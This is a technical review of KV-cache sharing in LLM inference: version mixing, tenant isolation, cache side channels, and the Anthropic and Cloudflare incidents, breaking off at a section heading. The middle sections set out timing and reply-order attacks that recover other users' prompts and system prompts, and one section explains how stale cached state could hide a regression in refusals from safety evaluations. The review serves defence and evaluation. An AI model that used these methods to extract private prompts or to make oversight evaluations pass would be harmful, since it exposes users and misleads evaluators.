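PipelineRL's engine pauses briefly to load new weights, then continues generating from the keys and values that earlier weights produced. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional setup. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar method, which saves the state of interrupted answers and reuses it with the next checkpoint. The training runs in *Motif 3* (2026) also kept existing state through each update.

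The two published measurements of the error use KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Piché and colleagues simulated answers of up to 2,048 tokens that spanned as many as 32 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model. Divergence from the newest model was only slightly higher when they kept the old state than when they recomputed it.

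Liu and colleagues used much longer texts and a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. With 32,000 tokens of state that was ten updates old, the divergence from recomputed state was small but measurable, at 0.00072, or 5.7 times the difference from rounding alone. The attention cache and the recurrent state contributed about equally. The team added cache clearing together with other fixes, so their improved training results don't show how much the clearing helped.

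Training can tolerate such errors because it can correct for them. The system records the probability with which it chose each token, and the trainer weights the token by

w = p_current / p_recorded

If the generating model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.3, the token's correction weight is 1.5. The recorded probability comes from the mixture of model weights and cached state that produced the token, so the correction also covers the effect of old cached state. *Motif 3* limits correction weights to between 0.2 and 5 so that no single token dominates. *MOLT* (2026) applies a similar correction to answers that mix versions, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that discards answers that span too many versions.

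A user who receives a mixed answer gets no such correction. A public release also changes the weights far more than one training step does. Good results with old state in training are therefore weak evidence that released versions can safely share it.

The state of a running answer disappears when the answer ends, but a popular prefix can stay in the cache through hundreds of updates because each use makes the engine less likely to evict it. A training system that keeps the state of running answers during an update should still stop new requests from loading prefixes cached under older versions.

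### Requests sent to the wrong servers at Anthropic

It can be hard to notice that part of a fleet is answering differently, as a 2025 fault at Anthropic shows. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August the company sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. The report attributes the problem to routing and does not mention cached state from another version.

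At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

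Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% go to the wrong server. If the router chose independently each time, about 330 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one or two. If it always kept users on the same server, eight users would get all the bad answers. Stickiness is useful during an update because it keeps conversations on one version, but it also concentrates a routing mistake on a few people. A router should check that a server has the right version and configuration before it reuses an earlier choice.

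Anthropic ran its usual benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but the evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the team didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

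Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to all platforms on 18 September. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch faults that exist only in live routing.

### What a shared cache does to an evaluation

A provider normally evaluates a new version before or during its release, often with the same test prompts it used on the old one. If both versions share a store whose key omits the weight version, the old version's run fills the store and the new version's run reads from it. An evaluation on a newly started worker then closely resembles the cold-start test, in which every request loaded old state. The results would come from a mixture of the two models, but the provider would record them as the new version's.

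Such a mixture can hide the change the evaluation is supposed to measure. In *CacheReforge* (2026), 32 successive adapter updates raised a model's score on a controlled task from 53.84% to 58.79% when it computed everything from scratch. With state from before the updates, it scored 54.75%, so a tester would have seen less than a fifth of the real improvement. On HotpotQA, the updates raised the score from 7.07% to 16.36%, but with old state it was 7.01%. The loss depended on which weights the updates changed, and some updates caused almost none.

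State cached by an old version can also carry the effects of that version's instruction training. Tao and colleagues tested the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has no instruction training. It usually repeated the question instead of answering, and scored 0%. When it loaded the instruction-trained version's state for the same 2,000-token prompt, it scored 91.15% with its own weights unchanged. Part of the behaviour that a tester would attribute to the weights therefore came from the cache.

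This matters for safety evaluations, which often check whether a model follows its standing instructions or refuses a harmful request. If a new version has become worse at refusing, reusing the old version's cache of the safety instructions could make it look as reliable as before. It could also hide a successful fix. These are inferences, because the experiments by Song, Tao and their colleagues graded labels, facts and reasoning, not refusals. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the prompt, and a cache is most likely to hold long sets of standing instructions.

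The provider can avoid the problem by disconnecting the external store, starting the evaluation with an empty worker cache, and recording the weight hash and the number of cached tokens with every result. Using a new salt for each run also works if the store's key includes the salt.

An outside evaluator with only public access can start each prompt with a random line so that nothing after it matches an earlier cache entry. This changes the prompt slightly, and it doesn't affect any hidden instructions the provider places before the evaluator's text. For those, the evaluator has to ask the provider how its cache keys identify the weights.

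A clean evaluation covers only the new version, so if the live service still shares state between versions, its users get behavior that nobody has evaluated. The provider should repeat a sample of the tests through the public route during the update, when both versions are running and the store is full.

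## Stopping tenants from learning about one another through a shared cache

Cache keys that identify the model weights prevent one version from reusing another's cached state. Two tenants who use the same version can still share valid state, and the faster response can reveal to one tenant what the other has sent.

### What a faster first token reveals

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the time to first token with and without a cached prefix, using a 7-billion-parameter model in vLLM on an NVIDIA A100. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the worker had to run prefill on the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was cached. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

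The two uncached times differ by 45.5 milliseconds over 672 tokens, or about 0.07 milliseconds per token. A match of one 16-token block therefore saves only about a millisecond, which ordinary variation between requests can hide. An observer needs either a long match or repeated measurements, and repeating a measurement is difficult because the first attempt adds the observer's own guess to the cache.

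The strength of the timing signal also depends on the system. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the timing gap between cache hits and misses grows with the length of the prefix and the size of the model. The gap shrinks on faster GPUs and almost disappears under heavy load, when queueing accounts for most of the delay.

How much an observer can learn depends on what they already know. To reconstruct unknown free text from 16-token blocks, they would have to guess 16 tokens at once, which means about 10⁸³ possibilities with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. But if every prompt in a banking application reads "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number, there are only 10⁸ possibilities, and checking one particular account takes a single request. Addagada points out that larger blocks don't prevent this check. It can disclose that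 somebody recently asked about that account, though it recovers no text that the observer didn't already have.

### What the published attacks achieved

The two best-known attacks use different signals. Both assume the attacker is an ordinary customer who can send prompts and observe the replies but has no access to the server.

In the PromptPeek attack, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, an attacker submits several guesses at another user's prompt together. SGLang can serve waiting requests in order of how much of each prompt is already in the cache, so the attacker can use the order of the replies to infer which guess matches.

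The tests used a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100. An attacker who knew the application's prompt template recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases on average. An attacker who knew the input recovered the template in 98%, and one with no background knowledge succeeded in 95%. An attacker who knew the template could learn a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

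These results apply when the attacker knows the server's default scheduling and eviction rules and the victim's state stays in memory long enough. How long it stays depends on memory size and request volume. The team simulated the traffic on its own server, so the success rates don't carry over directly to a commercial service with many machines.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured delays instead, which works under any scheduling order. They assume the attacker has a stable network connection and has first studied the system's timing offline. They recognised cache hits on single tokens with 99% accuracy and recovered system prompts (an application's standing instructions) with 89.0% accuracy, using about 111 requests per token. At that rate, a 200-token system prompt would take about 22,000 requests. The token-by-token method needs a cache that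 can match single tokens, and Addagada reports that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows one-token blocks.

Later tests confirm that the attack's success varies widely with the model. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran the Early Bird attack on an SGLang server that handled one request at a time, which favours the attacker. It identified the hidden item for 92.4% of targets on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% on an 8-billion one and 6.2% on a 1.8-billion one. A newer attack based on the order of replies succeeded in 68% to 82% of cases at all three sizes. Using a small model therefore gives some protection against timing attacks but little against attacks based on reply order.

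### Caches that match prompts by meaning

A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one when a new prompt means nearly the same as an earlier one. It converts each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for a stored embedding that is close enough. An observer can therefore test whether someone has asked about a topic without guessing their exact words.

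Song, Pang and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default settings. They distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy in one attempt and 95.4% after five, while about 5% of misses looked like hits. The timing signal is strong because a hit skips generating the whole answer, which saved 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's runs.

Salting a hash doesn't separate tenants in a semantic cache, because the lookup compares embeddings, and different salts leave those just as similar. Addagada concludes that each tenant needs its own index. Each model version also needs its own, or users of the new version will receive answers that the old version generated.

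Song, Pang and colleagues suggest removing private details from prompts before the cache compares them, which added about 4% overhead in preliminary tests. An operator doing this has to make sure that questions about two different people don't become identical, because the cache could then answer a question about one person with the response about the other.

### Separate caches and keyed salts

The most direct defence is to stop tenants from sharing cached state, either with a separate cache region for each or with a salt. KVGov, the system that Addagada proposes, derives the salt from the tenant's authenticated identity:

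salt = HMAC(secret, tenant ID)

HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody without the server's secret can compute another tenant's salt. The same tenant gets the same salt on every worker and can still reuse its own prefixes. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. As with any salt, the protection fails if an external store omits the salt from its keys.

Addagada tested KVGov only in a simulation, where attacks succeeded 100% of the time without the salt and 0% with it. Addagada says both figures follow from how the simulation is built. Better evidence comes from Yan and Zhang, who ran three published attacks on a real server. Every attack had a success rate of 0.0% with salts and at most 1.0% with a separate cache per tenant.

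Isolation slows responses because tenants can no longer reuse one another's cached work. In the same study, it raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. The slowdown grows steeply near the server's limit. When 64 tenants shared one prefix on the 8-billion-parameter model, isolation made almost no difference at 8 requests per second, but at 16 it raised the delay from 0.54 to 1.86 seconds.

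Yan and Zhang give a formula for the loss of capacity:

capacity with sharing / capacity with isolation = 1 + h × p / w

Here h is the share of requests that lose a cache hit, p is the GPU time needed to recompute the prefix, and w is the average GPU time per request with sharing. If half the requests lose a hit worth 80 milliseconds and the average request takes 100 milliseconds, the ratio is 1.4, so the server would need 40% more capacity for the same traffic. In their throughput test, the ratio was about 1.6.

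Addagada also proposes adding the salt later in the prompt, at the first block that contains private text. All tenants could then share the public instructions before it. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, a worker would compute 8 blocks instead of 133, and the first token would take about 41 milliseconds. This keeps 93% of the time that full sharing saves, though the figure is an extrapolation. vLLM can currently add a salt only at the first block. The method also leaves the shared instructions unprotected, so it suits text that the provider has published but not a customer's confidential system prompt.

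### Sharing only some prefixes

SafeKV tries to isolate only sensitive text. According to Pennas and colleagues, who reimplemented it because its code isn't public, every new cache entry starts as private. Fixed rules check the prompt first, a small language model checks what the rules can't settle, and the model being served decides any cases still in doubt. Other tenants can reuse only the text that passes.

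In tests, SafeKV protected 96.95% of prompts that contained private information, but it missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". The small model that checks for private information took 1.8 seconds on average, and no other tenant could reuse the prefix in the meantime. The model also took up GPU memory that the cache could have used. SafeKV performed much better when the checking model had its own GPU, so its poor speed in the other tests was partly due to sharing one.

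Pennas and colleagues developed CacheSolidarity, which tracks who reuses cached text and ignores what the text means. Each cache entry records its first user. Suppose user 1 sends a common template followed by a name, and user 2 sends the same template with another name. User 2 can reuse the template, but the system flags the last block that the two prompts share. If user 3 then sends the template with user 1's name, reuse stops at the flagged block and the worker computes the rest, so user 3 gets a reply no faster than if the guess were wrong. User 1 can still reuse the whole prompt.

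CacheSolidarity provably prevents an observer from learning about other users' cached text, with two exceptions. The first is when the secret is in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. The second is when the first person to reuse a template guesses the secret, because the flag comes too late. In four collections of real prompts, 0.01% to 1.35% had a secret in the first block, and a language model guessed the secret on its first try in 1.5% to 5.0%. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts.

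The first-guess figures understate the risk from an observer who wants to check one particular name, since that observer already has the guess and needs only one attempt. Rarely used templates are the most exposed, because other customers will usually have triggered the flag on popular ones.

Average delay stayed within 5% to 10% of the delay with full sharing. CacheSolidarity can switch its protection off when load makes cache hits and misses hard to distinguish. An attacker might try to create load so that the protection switches off. Pennas and colleagues argue that averaging over recent requests and keeping the flags in place make this difficult, but they didn't test that claim.

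### Hiding the hit instead of preventing it

Mirage lets tenants share the cache but delays replies when a user seems to be guessing what is in it. For each sensitive prefix, it keeps a score that rises by 1 whenever a user sends a new continuation and falls by 0.5% per second. A user's first continuation brings the score to 1, which is too low to trigger a delay. A second one soon afterwards brings it to almost 2, and Mirage starts to delay replies under that prefix.

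Mirage makes a cache hit look like a miss by estimating how long a slow miss currently takes and holding the first token until that much time has passed. It delays the later tokens by the same amount, because they would otherwise arrive in a burst that reveals the hit. It also releases simultaneous replies in random order, which hides the signal that PromptPeek uses. The GPU still reuses the cached state, so the delay uses no computing capacity.

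With Mirage, the three attacks that Yan and Zhang tested succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases. A legitimate first request under a sensitive prefix took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 during an attack. Ordinary users can also trigger Mirage's delay if they all share one score. In a stress test of this, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each authenticated user a separate score removed these delays in a simulation. But an attacker with 100 verified accounts could then make 100 guesses without delay.

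The table compares the evidence for the defences. Its percentages measure different things, because Pennas and colleagues counted protected prompts and Yan and Zhang counted successful attacks.

| Defence | Measured protection | Main cost | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or salt per tenant | Attack success of 0% to 1.0% | All reuse between tenants | No, but knowing the method doesn't reveal another tenant's salt |
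| KVGov | 0% in simulation, by construction | The same | No; it relies on a secret key |
| SafeKV | 96.95% of prompts protected; attack success up to 2.0% | Checking time, and reuse of text judged sensitive | Not in either comparison |
| CacheSolidarity | 96.12% of prompts protected | Some reuse of harmless text | Proof covers its rules, with two exceptions; attacks on the switch untested |
| Mirage | Attack success of 0% to 0.4% | Delay under suspicious prefixes | Yes |

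### What Mirage's proof assumes

Yan and Zhang prove a lower limit on the number of requests an attacker needs. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Mirage treats the prefix as sensitive, counts every guess under that same prefix, and has already started to delay replies.
2. Once the observer knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens give no further clue about the cache.
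3. The first-token times of hits and misses are almost the same. Their distributions differ by at most δ, where 0 means identical and 1 means fully distinguishable.

If each undelayed guess reveals at most one bit, an attacker who wants to recover the secret without error needs at least

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

requests, where N is the number of undelayed guesses and H is the secret's uncertainty in bits. A random eight-digit account number has 26.6 bits. With one undelayed guess and δ = 0.06, the limit is about 430 requests. An attacker who can test only one number at a time would need far more. Still, 430 requests isn't many, so the formula alone doesn't establish that an attack is impractical.

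The value of 0.06 is also optimistic. To estimate it, Yan and Zhang gave an attacker full knowledge of Mirage's design and trained a classifier to separate delayed hits from real misses. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they calculated δ as 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. But this test used the smallest model, which has the weakest signal. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used only the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63. The same calculation gives δ = 0.26 and a limit of about 100 requests. A better classifier might find a larger difference, because no single test can establish the maximum.

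Yan and Zhang also considered an attacker who waits for the score to fall between guesses. Under idealised conditions, this attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases, but it required the victim's state to stay in the cache for hours. They argue that other traffic would evict it long before then. That is plausible for a busy GPU, but an external store may keep state much longer, so an operator who uses one would need to make the score fall more slowly.

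The operator partly controls whether the first assumption holds. The safest setting treats a whole private service as sensitive instead of relying on a list of sensitive words. The operator also has to keep the count of cached tokens out of replies.

### When one group's traffic evicts another's state

None of these defences guarantees a tenant any cache memory. Even with separate keys, tenants usually share one pool of cache blocks, and a tenant that keeps sending new prompts can push out everyone else's prefixes. This happens because the usual policy evicts the least recently used blocks, regardless of which tenant filled the memory.

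*Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) proposes PrefixShield, a system that gives each group credit at a fixed rate and deducts one credit for each new block the group creates. Cache hits use no credit. With the standard settings, a group receives 40 credits per second and can save up to 192.

Suppose a group sends two new prompts of 1,536 tokens every second. It creates 192 blocks per second, each using one credit, and earns 40 credits, so its balance falls by 152 per second. Starting from 192, its balance reaches −1,328 after ten seconds, and it would need about 33 seconds without new blocks to return to zero. PrefixShield still admits the group's blocks and lets it use any free memory. When memory runs out, it evicts blocks first from the group with the largest debt, adjusted for each group's entitlement. A group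 in debt also can't protect its blocks by sending the same prompts again.

Wang and Buyya tested this in vLLM with a deliberately small cache of 511 usable blocks. A victim group kept reusing four prefixes that filled 384 of those blocks, while another group sent competing traffic. The table shows the share of the victim's prompt tokens that came from the cache.

| Competing traffic | Evict least recently used | S3-FIFO, which favours reused blocks | Fixed half for each group | PrefixShield |
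|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stream of new prompts | 5.5% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| Slow stream of new prompts | 92.6% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| New prompts, each sent twice | 92.9% | 94.0% | 26.3% | 96.0% |

Fixed halves did worst because the victim needed 384 blocks and got 255, and a quota protects a group only if its working set fits. PrefixShield had little advantage over S3-FIFO against slow traffic, and under the constant stream it barely changed the slowest first-token times (1,428 milliseconds instead of 1,440). It helped much more in a cache of 4,096 blocks, where PrefixShield raised the victim's hit rate from 4.9% to 84.9%. With 32 groups in a cache of that size, the prototype takes about 3 milliseconds to choose which blocks to evict, so a large service would need a faster implementation.

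Model versions compete for shared memory in the same way. Version-specific keys stop a new version from loading the old one's state, but both versions still store their prefixes in any memory they share. Two adapters on one worker compete for its GPU memory, and two versions on separate workers compete for space in the external store.

An operator could treat each version as a group and charge it for new blocks. This would extend Wang and Buyya's results, which cover only groups that used one model. During a rolling update, the new version would go into debt while filling its empty cache and would be the first to lose blocks. The operator would have to give it extra credit until its cache has filled.

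### Deciding who may share what

The operator can settle the question in this order:

1. **Do the requests use the same weights, adapter and number format?** If not, they need separate keys, however much the tenants trust each other.
2. **May the tenants see each other's prompts?** If so, they can share a salt. Commercial providers draw this boundary in different places. Pennas and colleagues list the organisation for OpenAI, the workspace for Anthropic and the project for Google's Vertex AI.
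3. **Is the common prefix public?** Strangers can safely share instructions that the provider has published, up to the last full block before any customer's text. With vLLM, this requires a change to the engine.
4. **Would it do harm if someone confirmed a single guess?** For medical, legal or account data it would, so those tenants need separate salts. For less sensitive data, CacheSolidarity or Mirage can preserve more of the reuse.

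If isolating sensitive tenants would take too much GPU capacity, the operator can set Mirage to delay every request under a sensitive prefix, including the first. In Yan and Zhang's test, this raised the time to first token from about 150 to 417 milliseconds but kept the savings in computation. A small timing signal remains, so this option is weaker than separate salts.

To estimate how much prefill work separate salts will add, the operator can log how many cached tokens came from another tenant's request. If 60% of input tokens come from the cache, as in the earlier examples, and 10 of those 60 percentage points come from other tenants, separate salts will increase prefill work by 25%. If other tenants account for 30 points, the increase is 75%. Tenants with long private conversations will usually be near 25%, because most of their hits come from their own earlier messages. Customers of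 one application with long common instructions will be nearer 75%.

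## Separating and clearing accelerator memory

Salts and cache keys control which stored blocks a request may look up, but they don't clear the memory that the engine assigns to the request. That memory usually still contains another request's keys and values, and only the engine's records keep the new request from reading them.

### How an engine assigns and reuses pages

When a worker starts, the engine loads the weights and reserves most of the remaining accelerator memory as one pool. It divides the pool into equal pages, which earlier sections call blocks. The accelerator's driver tracks the pool as one allocation belonging to one process. Driver and hardware protections between processes therefore do not apply when the engine reassigns a page from one customer's request to another's.

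Suppose each page holds 16 tokens. Request A has 40 tokens, so the engine gives it pages 1, 2 and 3, and A fills the first two and half of the third. When A ends, the engine returns the three pages to its list of free pages without erasing them. Request B then arrives with 20 tokens and gets pages 1 and 2. It overwrites all of page 1 and the first 4 positions of page 2. The other 12 positions in page 2 still hold A's keys and values. B's answer is still correct because the engine has recorded B's length as 20 tokens and the attention kernel stops after the twentieth.

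The leftover data is harmless if a request reads only positions that it has filled itself or loaded through a valid cache hit, and if nothing else writes to a page while the request is using it. A wrong length breaks the first condition, and a badly timed write breaks the second.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that engines commonly overwrite old pages instead of erasing them because it is faster. Prefix caching is another reason not to erase pages, since it reuses state left in pages that earlier requests have released.

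The engine reassigns pages between requests most often when memory is short. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes two ways to free pages when the pool is full and requests are still growing. The engine can drop one request's cached state and run its prefill again later, or it can move pages to host memory. In both cases another request gets the pages before the first has finished, so the engine has to update its records for both requests correctly.

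### Other customers' text in Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 answers

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, some customers of Cloudflare's Workers AI service received answers containing text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

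Cloudflare offered GLM-5.3 with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the page pool on its prefill servers held only 681,280, or 65% of that. The company had been more cautious with the previous model. Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced a window of 262,144 tokens, a quarter of what the model supports.

Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before the launch. It assumed that SGLang would refuse a prompt that didn't fit and return an error, Cornelißen reports. From that account and the one in Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the fault developed as follows:

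1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, and the decode server reserved pages for it.
2. SGLang marked the request as rejected on the prefill side and replaced the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
3. A later check looked at whether the request had finished and ignored the rejection, so the request continued.
4. The prefill server wrote one page, and the decode server read every page it had reserved.
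5. The model answered from whatever those pages contained, and the customer received a normal success code.

With 16-token pages, a 700,000-token prompt would need 43,750 pages, and the prefill server would have filled one of them. The rest held state from earlier requests to the same model. The answers were probably fluent because the same weights had produced that state. The model processes another customer's keys and values as if they were part of the current request's context.

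The same SGLang fault can also produce garbled output. Another user had reported it to the project on 6 July, seven weeks before Cloudflare's launch, but described only garbled output, not a leak. Operators should treat garbled answers to very long prompts as a possible leak until they know the cause.

Cloudflare's pre-launch tests covered status codes, streaming and speed. They didn't check whether the answers were right, so a fluent answer to the wrong text would have passed.

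Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill pool now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and SGLang rejects prompts that are too long before any data moves between servers. Cloudflare also compares pool size with context length before each deployment.

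Cloudflare reports that the fault affected 155 responses, all to prompts above the 681,280-token limit, and no other model on the service. No outsider has checked that count. The company found no sign of deliberate exploitation, and the requests looked like ordinary work with long documents. The cause is well established, because Cloudflare reproduced the leak and the SGLang team fixed the fault in its own code. Anyone who knew about the fault could have triggered it with a long enough prompt, but the text returned depended on which pages happened to be free.

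### Why the two pools can differ in size

A mismatch like Cloudflare's can arise from reasonable choices. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, published a few weeks before the GLM-5.3 launch, describes different setups for prefill and decode servers. The decode servers for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model, store the cache in 8-bit numbers, which raises capacity from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. The prefill servers keep the cache at 16 bits because prefill is slightly faster that way.

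The weights can differ too. For GLM-5.2, Cloudflare uses 4-bit weights for decode and 8-bit weights for prefill. The 4-bit version takes up 421 GB instead of 705 GB, which leaves more room for cached state. Both choices give the prefill servers less space for tokens than the decode servers, so a prompt can fit on the decode servers but overflow the prefill servers. It is unclear whether these choices caused the gap on GLM-5.3.

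The operator should therefore compare the context window with the pool on each side. SGLang logs the pool size at startup. Cornelißen advises lowering the context length if the pool is smaller, and repeating the comparison after any change to the weights, their precision or how the model is split across accelerators.

### Writes that arrive after a page has changed hands

After the incident, the SGLang team described a related group of faults that it calls "distributed use-after-free". These faults break the second condition because one request's data is written to a page that another request is using.

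When prefill and decode run on separate servers, the cached state usually travels by RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine's network card write directly into another machine's memory. According to llm-d, a project for running engines across a cluster, SGLang's prefill server pushes the state to the decode server. Suppose the prefill server is sending 100 pages for request A, and the customer disconnects after 60. The decode server releases A's pages and gives one of them to request B. If the prefill server hasn't stopped yet, its next write can put A's keys and values into B's page. The decode server's engine isn't involved in the transfer, so it can't block the write.

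To prevent this, the decode server has to keep A's pages off the free list until no more writes can arrive. A time limit protects less well than a confirmation from the prefill server, because a congested network can delay a write beyond any limit the operator chose.

vLLM works the other way round, and its decode server pulls the state from the prefill server. A late write from a cancelled request is then less of a concern, but the prefill server could release and refill a page before the decode server has copied it. Either design needs the two servers to agree on when a page is free.

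According to Cornelißen, default SGLang configurations have had these faults since the 0.4 series of early 2025. They affect installations that separate prefill from decode and transfer the state with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server without such a transfer isn't affected. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL installations by default, but MORI installations need 0.5.22, which is also Cloudflare's recommended minimum. Some fixes come only with 0.5.23, and older series won't receive any fixes. The SGLang team lists temporary settings for operators who can't yet upgrade from 0.5.19 or 0.5.20, but says these don't replace the update.

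### An unconfirmed report of mixed pages in vLLM

A 2026 bug report about vLLM, number 39146, claims that pages can also get mixed up on a single server. *KV Block Corruption in Base Scheduler*, a summary of the report, describes four or five simultaneous requests to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model always chose the most likely token, yet identical prompts produced completely different outputs. The requests shared no prefixes. The reporter reran the recorded requests without speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens, and got consistent results, so that feature seems not to be the cause.

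The reporter suspects that the engine reuses pages wrongly when it assigns them in a different order. The summary also mentions a proposed fix for a race in vLLM's prefix-cache lookup, but the reporter considers the race a separate problem because these requests shared no cached content.

The evidence doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. Batch size alone can change a model's wording, and a small model may be especially prone to this. Different outputs under load therefore don't establish that any request read another's pages. Text that could only have come from another prompt would be much stronger evidence, and so would the same divergence with batch-invariant kernels.

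### What erasing pages would cost and prevent

The engine could fill a page with zeros before giving it to a new request. In Cloudflare's case this would have kept anyone else's text out of the customer's answer, but the answer would still have been useless. A zero key scores 0 against any query, so its weight in the attention formula is exp(0) = 1 before normalisation, while its zero value adds nothing to the output. The unfilled pages would therefore have diluted the little real state there was.

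Writing the zeros takes little time. An NVIDIA H100 can write about 3.35 TB per second to its memory. At that rate, clearing the 131 MB that a 1,000-token prompt needs on the 8-billion-parameter example model takes about 0.04 milliseconds. Clearing the 42 GB of a 128,000-token sequence on the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 12.5 milliseconds if a single H100 does it. These are lower limits because the engine also has to start the operation and wait for it to finish, and small scattered pages are slower to write than one continuous block.

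The timing of the erasure matters more. If the engine erases pages as soon as a request releases them, later requests can't reuse them through prefix caching. In the earlier example, where 60% of input tokens come from cache, losing all of that reuse would multiply prefill work by 2.5. Erasing a page only when the engine reassigns it avoids this, because the engine is about to discard the contents anyway. But old prompts then stay in memory for as long as the page is free, which a customer with a deletion requirement may not accept. The operator can erase that customer's pages on release and give up reuse only for its requests.

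Erasing a page can destroy valid state if the zeros arrive after the new request has begun to write. It also can't stop a late write that arrives after the page has been cleared.

### Checking pages before use

Cloudflare built a check that compares page records before the model reads the pages. Each page has a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page, and the server records which pages each request should use and their tags. For example, if request A holds page 7 with tag 12 and the engine gives that page to request B, the tag becomes 13. If A still has a leftover reference to page 7 with tag 12, the tags don't match, so the server aborts A instead of returning an answer from B's page.

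In Cloudflare's test, the check lowered throughput by 0.38% to 0.79% and raised the delay of the slowest 5% of requests by at most 0.8%. The test used two prefill and two decode servers and handled at most eight requests at once. In the same post, Cloudflare measures decoding with up to 64 simultaneous requests, so the slowdown at full load is less certain. Operators switch the check on for each deployment separately, and it covers only some decode operations.

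The check existed before the GLM-5.3 incident, but it might not have helped even if it had been running on that model. The decode server read pages that it had correctly reserved for the request, so their tags would have matched. The system had no record of whether the prefill server had filled them.

SGLang now offers a checksum, a short number computed from the transferred state. The decode server recomputes it and checks that the two match. The option is off by default because of the extra work, and it doesn't yet support every model architecture. The table shows what each measure should do against three faults, based on how it works. Nobody has published a test that compares the measures.

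| Measure | Request reads pages it never filled | Late write lands in a reassigned page | Request keeps a reference to a page it has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros before reassignment | Stops disclosure; answer still wrong | No protection | No protection once the new owner has written |
| Page tags | Probably misses it | Misses it if the tag check covers only reads | Aborts the request |
| Checksum after transfer | Detects it if the checksum covers all reserved pages | Detects it if the write arrives before the comparison | Misses it if it happens later |
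| Length check before admission | Prevents the Cloudflare case | No protection | No protection |

An operator with separate prefill and decode servers has good reason to use both the length check and the updated transfer code, because they add little overhead and address known faults. Tags and zeros add further protection against mistakes that nobody has found yet.

### Leftovers in on-chip memory

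Data left in memory can also leak between separate processes if the hardware doesn't clear it. Kernels use local memory, a small, fast memory on the chip, as a scratchpad. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on some GPUs, a kernel could read what the previous kernel had left there, even if the previous kernel belonged to another user's program.

In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters and a listening program ran as separate processes on the same AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The listener recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a kernel, or about 181 MB per question to the model. To reconstruct the answer, it looked for the inputs to the model's last layer and multiplied them by that layer's weights. This works only if the attacker knows which model is running and has its weights, as with an openly published model.

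The leak affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but Sorensen and Khlaaf didn't find it on NVIDIA's. Apple had fixed it in its M3 and A17 chips by the time of publication, Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices, and Imagination corrected its driver. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between processes and stops them from running side by side. This mode reduces speed, so it is off unless an administrator turns it on.

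The attacker must run a program on the victim's GPU, which a customer who can only send prompts to an engine can't do. The attack matters to an operator who rents parts of a GPU to customers running their own code, or whose engine runs alongside someone else's software.

### Four ways to divide accelerators between processes

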